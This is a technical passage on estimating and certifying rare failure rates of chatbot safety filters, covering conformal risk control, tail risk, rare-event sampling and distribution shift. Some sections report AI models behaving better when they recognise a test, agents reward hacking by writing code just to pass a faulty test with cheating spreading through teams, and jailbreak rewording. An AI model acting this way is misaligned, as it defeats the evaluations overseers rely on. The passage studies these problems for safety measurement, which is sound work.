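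In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) let t determine the decisions themselves. For each t on a list, a model picks the action with the lowest expected loss in excess of t. Hoeffding's inequality, with δ divided among the candidates, then gives an upper confidence bound on the CVaR for each t from the calibration data. All the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the operator may choose t on the calibration data. Dividing δ widens the margin, and the high-confidence guarantee requires i.i.d. cases.

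They tested the method on a simulated radio mast that aims its beam using a rough estimate of a phone's position. The loss was the share of transmission capacity lost, and the target was an average loss of at most 0.25 over the worst 20% of cases, with 95% confidence. With 12,000 calibration cases and 30 values of t, the method met the target in all 500 test draws. A method that targets VaR exceeded the 0.25 limit in 53.4% of them. The 500 draws varied the test data but not the calibration set, so they do not test the 95% confidence level.

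A simpler version of the task shows why the VaR method did badly. The error in the phone's estimated direction was either +3° or −3°, and the tail was the worst 30% of cases. Once the chance of +3° reached 70%, the VaR method aimed the beam entirely for that case, because failures in the remaining 30% no longer affected its objective. The CVaR method moved the beam gradually and kept some protection against the less likely error.

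For the worst 20% of cases, the transformed loss can be as high as 5, and with 12,000 cases Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of up to about 0.08 to the measured CVaR. For the worst 1%, the transformed loss can be as high as 100, and the margin with the same number of cases would be about 1.6, which is more than the largest possible untransformed loss.

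## How much data rare failures require

The rarer the failure a company wants to rule out, the more rated prompts it needs. The target determines the minimum number, and changing the risk measure or the calibration rule does not lower it.

### Counting cases for a yes/no failure

Suppose raters record only whether a reply is a severe failure (1) or not (0), and the company wants a failure rate of at most α. Conformal risk control adds one imaginary failure to the n prompts, so the padded average is 1/(n + 1) even if none of the prompts fails. The company can use the method only if n is at least 1/α − 1. A target of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 prompts. If each case is a day's traffic instead of a prompt, collecting 9,999 cases takes more than 27 years.

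A guarantee with 95% confidence requires about three times as many cases. If the true failure rate were exactly α, the chance of seeing no failures among n independent prompts would be (1 − α)ⁿ. The company needs this chance to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least about ln(20)/α, or roughly 3/α.

| Target failure rate | Marginal guarantee, no failures | 95% confidence, no failures | 95% confidence, one failure |
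|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

A good filter can fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is half the target of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 prompts contains 1.5 failures on average and has only a 22% chance of containing none. For an 80% chance of passing, the company would need to test about 195,000 prompts and allow up to 12 failures.

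Without further assumptions, no method can reach 95% confidence with less data than the figures given for that level. A method that accepted fewer than 30,000 failure-free prompts as proof of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would wrongly accept a filter with exactly that rate on more than 5% of calibration sets. Graded losses don't lower the requirement, because a bound that holds for every loss distribution must also hold for yes/no losses.

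The simple Hoeffding bound needs far more prompts than the minimum. With 999 prompts and 95% confidence, it cannot certify a mean below 0.039. Its margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts, so certifying a mean of 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million prompts.

Labelling samples of this size is expensive. The toxicity experiment of Chen and colleagues used up to 32 candidate replies per prompt, and at that rate 30,000 prompts could require 960,000 ratings. An automated judge is cheaper, but its errors matter more as failures get rarer. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless prompt in 1,000, a perfect filter would appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 prompts, ten times the target rate. If the judge misses half of the real failures, the true failure rate can be twice the certified one.

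### Counting cases for the tail

Bounding CVaR does not reduce the data needed, because only about n(1 − β) of the cases lie in the tail. If the tail holds ten cases and their losses have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the measured CVaR is at least 0.09.

The marginal method of Yeh and colleagues shows the same limit. Its imaginary case adds B/((1 − β)(n + 1)) to the padded average when t is 0, and no other t gives a lower total if all the real losses are 0. For B = 1, the lowest CVaR that the method can certify is therefore:

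| Calibration cases | β = 0.95 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 | About 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

With 1,000 cases and β = 0.999, the bound is useless because no loss can exceed 1 anyway. At 95% confidence, the lowest certifiable values are about three times as high, capped at 1.

Limiting total failures to 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 prompts, whether the target is set for the mean (0.0001) or for CVaR (such as 0.01 at β = 0.99 or 0.1 at β = 0.999). A tail measure gives more weight to the worst cases in the sample without increasing their number.

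The data requirement can grow even faster for high-confidence bounds. Kolla and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error of the measured CVaR, and one term in that limit depends on n(1 − β)². Keeping that term constant while moving from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% takes 100 times as much data, compared with ten times for the padding. The real requirement may be lower, because the actual error can be smaller than the limit.

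To make statements about rarer failures, an operator needs something besides labelled cases, such as an assumption about the shape of the tail or access to the model's internals.

### Extrapolating from the largest scores

Conformal prediction has the same minimum sample size. If the allowed miss rate α is below 1/(n + 1), its prediction interval is infinitely wide. Pasche and colleagues avoid this problem with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of floods larger than any on record.

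The theory applies to scores that measure how far each outcome exceeded its prediction. For most common distributions, the scores S above a high cut-off u approximately follow a generalized Pareto curve:

P(S > y) ≈ P(S > u) × (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Pasche and colleagues place u at the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, fit σ and ξ to the scores above it, and use the fitted curve to estimate quantiles beyond the largest observed score.

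Small errors in ξ have large effects that far into the tail. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores exceed the cut-off u, where u is 2 and σ is 1. The score that 1 case in 10,000 exceeds is then 10.6 if ξ is 0.1, 16.9 if ξ is 0.25, and 29.5 if ξ is 0.4. These values of ξ are hard to distinguish with only 50 scores above the cut-off, because the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.18.

Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile. For α = 0.0001, they take a 99.995% confidence interval for the 99.995% quantile. They prove that the resulting prediction interval has the required coverage if the confidence interval is valid. Whether the confidence interval is valid depends on how well the curve fits.

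Simulations tested the method with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and α from 0.001 to 0.00001. Standard conformal prediction mostly gave infinite intervals. Quantiles taken directly from the fitted curve gave finite intervals, but missed the true value too often when the calibration set was small. With heavy-tailed noise, the cautious version met the target on average in every setting when it started from the true quantiles, and fell slightly short in one setting when it started from a neural network's predictions. Its intervals were often wider than necessary, especially for data with light tails. With 1,000 cases and the smallest α, the computation had numerical problems in up to 85% of repetitions.

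In a second test, Pasche and colleagues forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. At the 99.99% level, the standard intervals were infinite, while the new ones were finite and met the target with every forecasting model. This is weak evidence, because a method that missed at exactly the permitted rate would average only about 1.4 misses in 38 years. If misses were independent, a method with twice that rate would still have a 23% chance of missing at most once. They also left out the years after 1999 because the distribution of the data had changed.

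Extrapolation loses the finite-sample, distribution-free guarantee. Pasche and colleagues point out that no method can bound quantiles beyond the range of the data without assumptions about the distribution. The chatbot company would also need a score that increases smoothly from ordinary cases to catastrophic ones. A yes/no loss has no intermediate values to extrapolate from, and human ratings cluster at the maximum of 1. If catastrophes have a separate cause, such as a software bug, their frequency can't be estimated from the milder losses.

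### Sampling harmful replies more often

A language model usually picks its words at random, so the same prompt can produce thousands of harmless replies and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

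To measure such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that produces harmful replies more often, and then correct for the alteration. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of reply x under the original and altered models, and let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

P(harm) = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

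The average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over replies from the altered model is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful reply the original can.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the altered model gives one 1 time in 5, with each harmful reply 2,000 times as likely as under the original. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful reply. The estimated rate for the original model is therefore (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. Plain sampling from the original model would need about 1.25 million replies for the same precision.

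Real savings are much smaller because the alteration raises the probability of some harmful replies far more than that of others. Angell and colleagues matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Their reference value is imprecise at that rate because it comes from 10,000 plain samples, which contain one harmful reply on average. They also excluded requests whose reference sample contained no harmful reply.

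The estimate can be badly wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful reply, each with probability 1 in 20,000, and the altered model produces one kind 20% of the time and the other 1 time in a million. Nearly all runs of 500 samples contain no reply of the second kind, so the estimate is about half the true rate, yet the weights look stable. In about 1 run in 2,000, such a reply appears and the estimate jumps to about 0.1, 1,000 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over all runs, but a company makes only one or a few.

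Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and try to limit it by penalizing altered models that concentrate on a few ways of failing. They tested their method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. At that probability, plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ replies for a relative error of 10%. Most of the events were appearances of a particular word or word fragment, because their true probabilities can be calculated precisely. For the rarest of these in GPT-2 Small, the method used on average more than 800 times less computing than plain sampling, even counting the search for the altered model. After that search, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of 15 of the true probability in 95% of runs. For events that required three words together, the method used at best 35 times less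 computing than plain sampling, and for the most common such event it used about 60 times more.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered. The method generates many replies in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy promising partial replies and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the estimate stays unbiased regardless of how the promising replies are chosen. In one test, a small model wrote a toxic story about 12.4 times in a million. The table compares estimates, in toxic stories per million, from 14,336 samples each. The figures for plain sampling are calculated.

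| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 12.4 | 29 | 84% |
| Angell and colleagues | 16.7 | 37 | 11% |
| Liu and colleagues, most efficient version | 12.9 | 20 | 3% |

The best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and the error in a single run could easily exceed the true value. A version that judged partial replies only by their toxicity so far did worse than plain sampling. Developers of a rival method made the comparison, so it may not show Angell and colleagues' method at its best.

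Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when a company widens its definition of harm after sampling. For another prompt, a broader definition raised the true rate of harmful replies to 289 in a million. Samples from the altered model of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate of 121 in a million, because that model was more likely to produce replies that were harmful under the old definition. The weighted ensemble gave an estimate of 285 in a million.

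None of these estimates is an upper bound with a stated confidence. Getting such a bound from Hoeffding's inequality, for example, requires a known maximum for each weighted term, and the ratio p(x)/q(x) can be extremely large. Angell and colleagues' method also requires a reliable automated judge and access to the model's weights.

The company still needs a representative sample of prompts, because all three methods estimate the failure rate for one prompt at a time. If every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a severe failure, precise estimates for a few prompts are enough to estimate the overall rate. But if 1 prompt in 10,000 always produces a severe failure and the others never do, a small sample will probably not include a failing prompt, however precisely the company measures each one.

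The probability of failure can vary greatly between prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. Estimates for 30% of the reworded requests also predicted the highest risk among the remaining 70% well. But the requests were split at random, so rewordings of the same request appeared in both groups, and the result is only weak evidence about requests on new subjects.

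### Predicting how long a prompt stays safe

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025) estimate how many replies a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They train a second model to predict this number and use conformal methods to turn the prediction into a lower bound. With a 90% target, the first unsafe reply should come no earlier than the bound for at least 90% of prompts. Once calibrated, the method gives a bound for a new prompt without sampling any replies. A company could use the bound to decide which prompts need more expensive checks.

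Many calibration prompts produce no unsafe reply before the sampling budget runs out. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt the methods of survival analysis to handle it. They sample replies for a random subset of the prompts and give more weight to prompts that had a lower chance of selection. For at least a share 1 − δ of datasets, coverage is at least the target minus

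√((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ)/n),

where γ is the largest weight a prompt can have.

A test of the method on RealToxicityPrompts used Llama 3.2 1B, about 20,000 calibration prompts and γ = 2. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target at every sampling budget, though the formula guarantees only about 86% coverage with 95% confidence.

The method still needs large samples. In this test, the cap on γ limited each bound to twice the average number of replies per calibration prompt. To promise 10,000 safe replies to any prompt, the company would have to budget for an average of 5,000 replies to each of 20,000 prompts, or 100 million replies in total. Even then, up to 10% of prompts could produce an unsafe reply sooner.

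The guarantee also holds only on average over all prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold within a group of prompts selected for their high or low bounds, and a company using the bounds to assign checks would select prompts this way. The guarantee requires i.i.d. prompts, so it does not cover users who change their prompts to get around the safeguards.

### Estimating failure from a network's internals

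All the sampling methods have difficulty with failures that nobody has managed to produce. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, argues that an AI system might even behave well on purpose whenever it suspects it is being tested. The paper proposes estimating the probability of catastrophe from the network's internal structure, without finding an input that causes one.

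In the proposal's example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all too large at once. If each is too large 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No practical amount of sampling could measure this probability directly. But if the quantities are not independent, the probability could be as high as 1%, which happens when the same inputs make all 20 too large.

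The method starts with a distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of the network's activations (its internal values) one layer at a time. The distribution at the last layer gives an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. When the method was proposed, it had not yet outperformed importance sampling in the group's experiments.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches by estimating how often a random input makes a given word fragment the top choice of small language models. Their importance-sampling methods search for inputs that produce the fragment. Their activation method splits the activations from each of n inputs into two parts, then recombines the parts into n² artificial activations. This gives a million combinations from a thousand inputs, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

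Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested these methods on events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The input searches often found nothing and returned zero, and recombining activations tended to overestimate rare events. Their own method moves towards the event in stages, so a probability of 1 in a million might become six steps of about 1 in 10 each. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it was more accurate in models with one and four layers, and about equal in a model with two. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they would be by a company worried about catastrophes, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

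In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted the more specific goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows, as it explains in *Competing with sampling*. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, when their layers are wide and their weights are random. The work also includes a demonstration of estimating low probabilities, according to the group's summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. A chatbot's weights have structure from training, and the 2026 paper suggests that extending the work to trained networks may require modeling that structure separately from the remaining randomness.

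## Checking that calibration data represent deployment

Every guarantee for a fixed threshold assumes that the company's rated prompts resemble the prompts its filter will later receive. Methods differ in how close the resemblance must be. When the target concerns rare failures, a mismatch too small to notice can invalidate the bound.

### Independent, exchangeable and stationary data

Cases that are i.i.d. are always exchangeable, and exchangeable cases are always stationary. Neither statement holds in reverse.

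| Data | i.i.d. | Exchangeable | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from a fixed log, with replacement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replies from one software release, with a defect that affects all of them or none | No | Yes | Yes |
| A persistent series, in which each value resembles the one before | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks that become more common every week | No | No | No |

To see what independence adds, suppose that each release of the chatbot has a 20% chance of a hidden defect that makes every reply that passes the filter harmful, and that no such reply is harmful otherwise. The company rates 999 prompts from one release. Their losses are exchangeable because their order carries no information, but they are not independent, since knowing one loss is enough to know the rest. The marginal guarantee still holds, because a defect would show up in the calibration data and the rule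 would then block every draft, while without a defect the next reply is harmless.

A high-confidence bound treats the 999 prompts as independent observations. For the 80% of calibration sets without the defect, the 95% exact binomial upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003, but the average rate over releases is 0.2. The bound is therefore wrong about releases in general for 80% of calibration sets instead of 5%, though it is still right about the release that the company tested. If the company keeps the same λ for the next release, even the marginal guarantee fails, because the new prompts are not exchangeable with the old ones. The average loss is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

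In a persistent series, values depend on their neighbours. If neighbouring losses have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the variance of the average is about (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19 times what it would be for independent losses. This means 1,000 such losses estimate the mean about as precisely as 53 independent ones, so a margin computed with n = 1,000 is too small by a factor of more than four.

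Stationarity isn't enough for the marginal guarantee either. In an extreme case, every prompt is an attack, and attackers keep improving their method, so each harmful draft gets a slightly lower machine score than the last. After 100,000 prompts, the company retrains its scoring model and the cycle starts again. If calibration begins at a random point in the cycle, the sequence is stationary. With 999 consecutive prompts and a target of 0.001, the rule sets λ at the lowest score of any harmful draft so far. The next harmful draft usually scores lower and passes, so the filter fails on the next prompt about 99% of the time, compared with 0.1% if the company had shuffled all the prompts first.

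### What each method assumes

| Guarantee | Bounding the mean | Bounding the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Exchangeable (conformal risk control) | Exchangeable (conformal risk control for VaR; Yeh and colleagues for CVaR, with t fixed on separate data) |
| High-confidence | i.i.d. (Bates and colleagues; Learn then Test) | i.i.d. (Snell and colleagues; Shi and colleagues). The 2025 method of Chen and colleagues also needs a large n and a positive density of losses |
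| Bayesian, with random weights | i.i.d. (Snell and Griffiths) | i.i.d. (Esfeh and colleagues) |

Tail methods need at least the same assumptions as methods for the mean. Chen and colleagues (2026) object that the guarantees of existing tail methods do not extend to data that drift or that an adversary chooses. That is true, but it is equally true of methods for the mean, so bounding the mean instead does not protect a company from a change in its users.

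### How a small shift raises the mean and CVaR

Let a share 1 − d of deployment cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and a share d from somewhere else. Nothing is known about the losses of the new cases except that they cannot exceed B. At any fixed λ,

new mean = (1 − d) × old mean + d × mean of the new cases ≤ old mean + B × d.

For CVaR, take t to be the old VaR. The average excess over t can rise by at most B × d, so the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives

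new CVaR ≤ t + E_new[(L − t)₊]/(1 − β) ≤ old CVaR + B × d/(1 − β).

We divide by 1 − β because the new cases can all land in the tail, which holds only that share of the traffic. The table gives the worst case for a yes/no loss with B = 1. Each column starts from a system that exactly meets its target.

| Share of new cases, d | Mean, target 0.001 | CVaR at 0.99, target 0.1 | CVaR at 0.999, target 0.1 |
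|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00101 | 0.101 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.011 | 1 | 1 |

When 1% of cases are new, the mean can be 11 times its target and the CVaR at 0.99 can reach the maximum. CVaR is no more fragile than the mean here, because for a yes/no loss the first two targets in the table set the same limit on failures, and the shift multiplies both risks by about the same factor until CVaR reaches its cap. The size of the increase relative to the target depends on how d compares with the failure rate that the target permits. With a mean target of 0.05, the same shift would raise the mean to at most 0.06. Tail targets are affected more in practice because operators use them to limit rare events.

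While d is below 1 − β, the new VaR at level β is bounded above by a higher quantile of the old distribution. With d = 0.005, for example, the new VaR at 0.99 is no higher than the old VaR at about 0.995. Once d reaches 1 − β, the VaR can jump to B.

These worst cases assume that every new case is a total failure. If the new cases instead have an average loss of 0.05, a 1% share of them raises the mean loss by at most 0.0005.

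In the original paper on conformal risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a different bound for shifted data. It uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. In the mixture above, this distance is at most d. Writing Z₁ to Z_n for the calibration cases and Z_{n+1} for the next case, they bound the expected loss by

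α + B × [TV(Z₁, Z_{n+1}) + … + TV(Z_n, Z_{n+1})].

With 999 calibration cases, each at a distance of 0.01 from the new case, the bound is α + 9.99B, which is useless because no loss can exceed B. The bound gets worse as the company collects more data, because the proof replaces every calibration case with one from deployment and adds a term for each replacement. When all calibration cases are i.i.d., the proof can replace only the new case, which adds B × d once. The sum is meant for calibration cases that differ from one another, such as prompts from several months with different users.

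The proposition includes no condition on how the cases depend on one another, but its proof adds up the distances, which requires independence. In the attack cycle above, every prompt has the same distribution when considered alone, so every distance is 0. The bound would then equal the target of 0.001, while the actual average loss is about 0.99.

### How the assumptions fail in AI systems

Calibration logs often omit part of the deployment traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, enterprise customers, traffic from outside developers and conversations with attached files, and they note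 that their estimates best represent the traffic that remained. A company that calibrates on such a log has no evidence about the excluded traffic, which could easily be more than 1% of the total.

Safety test sets are usually harder than the traffic a model sees in deployment. In the system card for GPT-5.2, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI warns that its test prompts are deliberately difficult and that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Calibrating on hard prompts will often make a filter too strict for ordinary users, and it still gives no guarantee against attacks missing from the test set.

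Model updates change the losses even if the users stay the same, because the loss on a prompt depends on the drafts the model writes. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two updates in October 2026 involving GPT-6 Luna. If a company needs months to rate the 30,000 prompts for a target of 1 in 10,000, its model may have changed before the rating is done. An update can also weaken existing defences. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests after it saw that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

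Attackers can respond to the filter by rewording failed requests until a harmful reply gets through, so the prompts in deployment depend on λ, unlike those in the calibration set. One automated attacker who sends 1% of the traffic is enough to make d equal to 0.01.

Even with the right prompts, the replies and their measured losses can be unrepresentative if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well after it recognized a test, according to the news site Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The model said it was being tested, or refused to answer, in about 13% of cases. When researchers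 suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, misaligned behaviour sometimes increased, though the model still did at least as well as earlier Claude models.

Suppose a chatbot never fails when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes a share r of the calibration cases. The measured failure rate is then (1 − r) times the real one. At r = 0.13, the real rate is 1.15 times the measured rate, and at r = 0.9 it is ten times as high. The company cannot determine r from the transcripts, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. More calibration data would not remove the bias, because the extra cases would have it too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

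When agents work together, one agent's failure can also cause others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code just to pass the test. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, 4% cheated when the record held only honest work, and 94% cheated when it showed a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

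If the company calibrated on single agents, it would record a failure rate of 7% for a model that fails 94% of the time in some teams. If only 1 agent in 100 saw an accepted cheat, the overall failure rate would rise by about 0.9 percentage points, which is nine times a target of 0.001. Wording can also matter. When single agents read one added sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence and with an empty record.

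Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the 94% figure does not measure how often such cascades start in real use. The effect also depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody labelled any work as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

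Vaid built 12 networks with about 3,000 agents in total. Counting each agent as a separate case would overstate the evidence, because agents in the same network influenced one another. A company that calibrated on this kind of data should treat each network as one case. With 12 cases, conformal risk control cannot certify an average loss below 1/13, or about 0.077.

### Checks before deployment

The usual way to test a filter is to calibrate it on part of the rated prompts and measure the loss on the rest. If the company splits the prompts at random, this test is almost useless for detecting shift. A random split makes the two parts exchangeable, so the filter will tend to pass even if the whole sample is a year out of date.

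The company learns more by splitting its prompts by time, calibrating on the oldest and testing on the newest. With 999 calibration prompts, yes/no losses and a target of 0.01, a filter should fail about 10 times on the next 1,000 prompts. Because both samples vary by chance, it will fail 20 times or more in about 3% of such tests even without a shift. The company therefore has reason to investigate if it counts 20 failures, but not if it counts 14.

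The data need a separate split by user, with all of each person's prompts on the same side. Otherwise the filter is tested on people whose prompts were already used to develop it. Repeated prompts from the same users also provide less information than the same number of prompts from different users. If 50 users supply 20 prompts each and losses from the same user have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 prompts give as much information about the mean as 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 95, independent prompts.

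The company can leave out one source at a time, such as a language, an app or a group of customers, calibrate on the others, and measure the loss on the one left out. This gives a rough estimate of how the filter might perform on unfamiliar traffic. If the worst source has an average loss of 0.08 when left out, and the company expects 5% of its future traffic to come from sources like it, the mean loss would rise by up to 0.004.

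For a new model, the company can draw prompts from recent traffic and have the new model answer them. Williams and colleagues tested this approach on several OpenAI models. They sampled real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. They then used an automated grader to estimate the rate of each kind of misbehaviour and compared the estimates with the rates after release. Across 60 comparisons, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The replayed conversations triggered about as much evaluation awareness as real traffic, and much less than traditional tests.

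Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst error was for a form of cheating that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

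To find the cause of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own traffic again in the test environment. Because the prompts were the same, any difference from its real replies had to come from the environment, for example from tools that worked differently. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A company can run the same check on its current model before calibrating. If replies in the calibration setup fail at a different rate from the logged replies to the same prompts, the setup is not representative, however carefully the company sampled the prompts.

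Another check needs no human ratings. The company mixes equal numbers of calibration and deployment prompts, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on held-out prompts. If the classifier is right clearly more than half the time, the sets differ. The classifier's inputs should include the drafts and their machine scores as well as the prompts, or the test will miss a model update.

A positive result does not show that the risk has gone up, because the classifier may have picked up a harmless difference, such as the name of a new film. The company should send its raters the prompts that look least like the calibration data. If it can describe the shift, it may be able to correct for it by reweighting the calibration cases. Otherwise, it can adjust λ while the system runs.

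### Why these checks miss shifts that matter in the tail

When failures are rare, a negative result from the classifier is weak evidence that the calibration data represent deployment. If the two sets have a total variation distance of d, no classifier can be right more than (1 + d)/2 of the time. For d = 0.01 that is 50.5%, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 62,000 held-back prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For d = 1 in 10,000, it would need more than 600 million, yet the earlier table shows that a shift of that size can double the CVaR at level 0.999.

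The classifier's overall accuracy is a poor statistic for this purpose, because a few new prompts among many familiar ones barely change it. Reading the prompts that the classifier ranks as most unusual works better. If 1% of deployment prompts are of a new and recognizable kind, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them. But if only 1 in 10,000 are, the company needs a sample of about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. The classifier also needs a few examples in its training data before it can learn to recognize the new kind.

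Some shifts don't show up in the features. A reworded attack may look like an ordinary question. Raters may also become more or less strict over time, which changes the losses without changing any prompt or reply. Rating a fresh sample of deployment cases can reveal reworded attacks, but the sample must again be large because failures are rare. To check whether raters' strictness has changed, the company can have its current raters rescore some of the original calibration replies.

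Even a small difference between forecast and real rates can be damaging. The real rate of calculator hacking exceeded the forecast by 33.5 cases per 100,000 replies, or about 0.03% of replies. If each case counts as a loss of 1 and every other reply as 0, the CVaR at level 0.999 was 0.352 instead of the forecast 0.017, while the mean loss was less than 0.0004 above its forecast.

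## Recalibrating for a known or limited shift

If the company knows something about how deployment will differ from calibration, it can often correct its threshold without collecting new ratings. The correction depends on whether the company knows how much the frequency of each kind of prompt will change, knows only an upper limit on that change, or is causing the change itself by replacing its model.

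### Weighting each calibration loss

Suppose teenagers wrote 10% of the calibration prompts but will write 55% of the deployment prompts, and the distribution of prompts within each age group stays the same. A teenager's prompt is then 5.5 times as probable in deployment as in calibration, and an adult's is half as probable. This factor, 5.5 or 0.5, is the prompt's *likelihood ratio*, w.

In their 2022 paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues use likelihood ratios as weights. For a new prompt x, the company deploys the largest λ for which

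(w₁L₁(λ) + … + w_nL_n(λ) + w(x)B)/(w₁ + … + w_n + w(x)) ≤ α.

The imaginary case still has the maximum loss B but now gets the new prompt's weight. When all weights are equal, the weighted rule is the same as the ordinary one.

The proof changes only in that the n + 1 prompts are no longer equally likely to be the next one. Each prompt's probability is proportional to its weight, so the weighted average of the losses is the expected loss on the next prompt. The guarantee is still marginal, and it requires that the losses for a given prompt have the same distribution in deployment as in calibration.

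The threshold now depends on who sends the prompt. In the example, the weights of the 1,000 calibration prompts sum to 1,000. At a target of 0.02, the weighted calibration loss can total at most 19.5 for an adult's prompt but only 14.6 for a teenager's. A very unusual prompt can make the target unreachable. If the new prompt has a weight of 50, the padded average is 50/1,050, or about 0.048, even when every calibration loss is 0. For any lower target, the filter blocks every draft.

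If no weight can exceed a known maximum W, the company can instead apply the ordinary rule to the weighted losses w_iL_i, with a cap of W × B. This gives one threshold for all prompts. It also covers shifts in the ratings if the company knows the ratio for each combination of prompt and rating.

### Effective sample size and estimated weights

Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. The usual measure of this loss is Kish's *effective sample size*,

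n_eff = (w₁ + … + w_n)²/(w₁² + … + w_n²).

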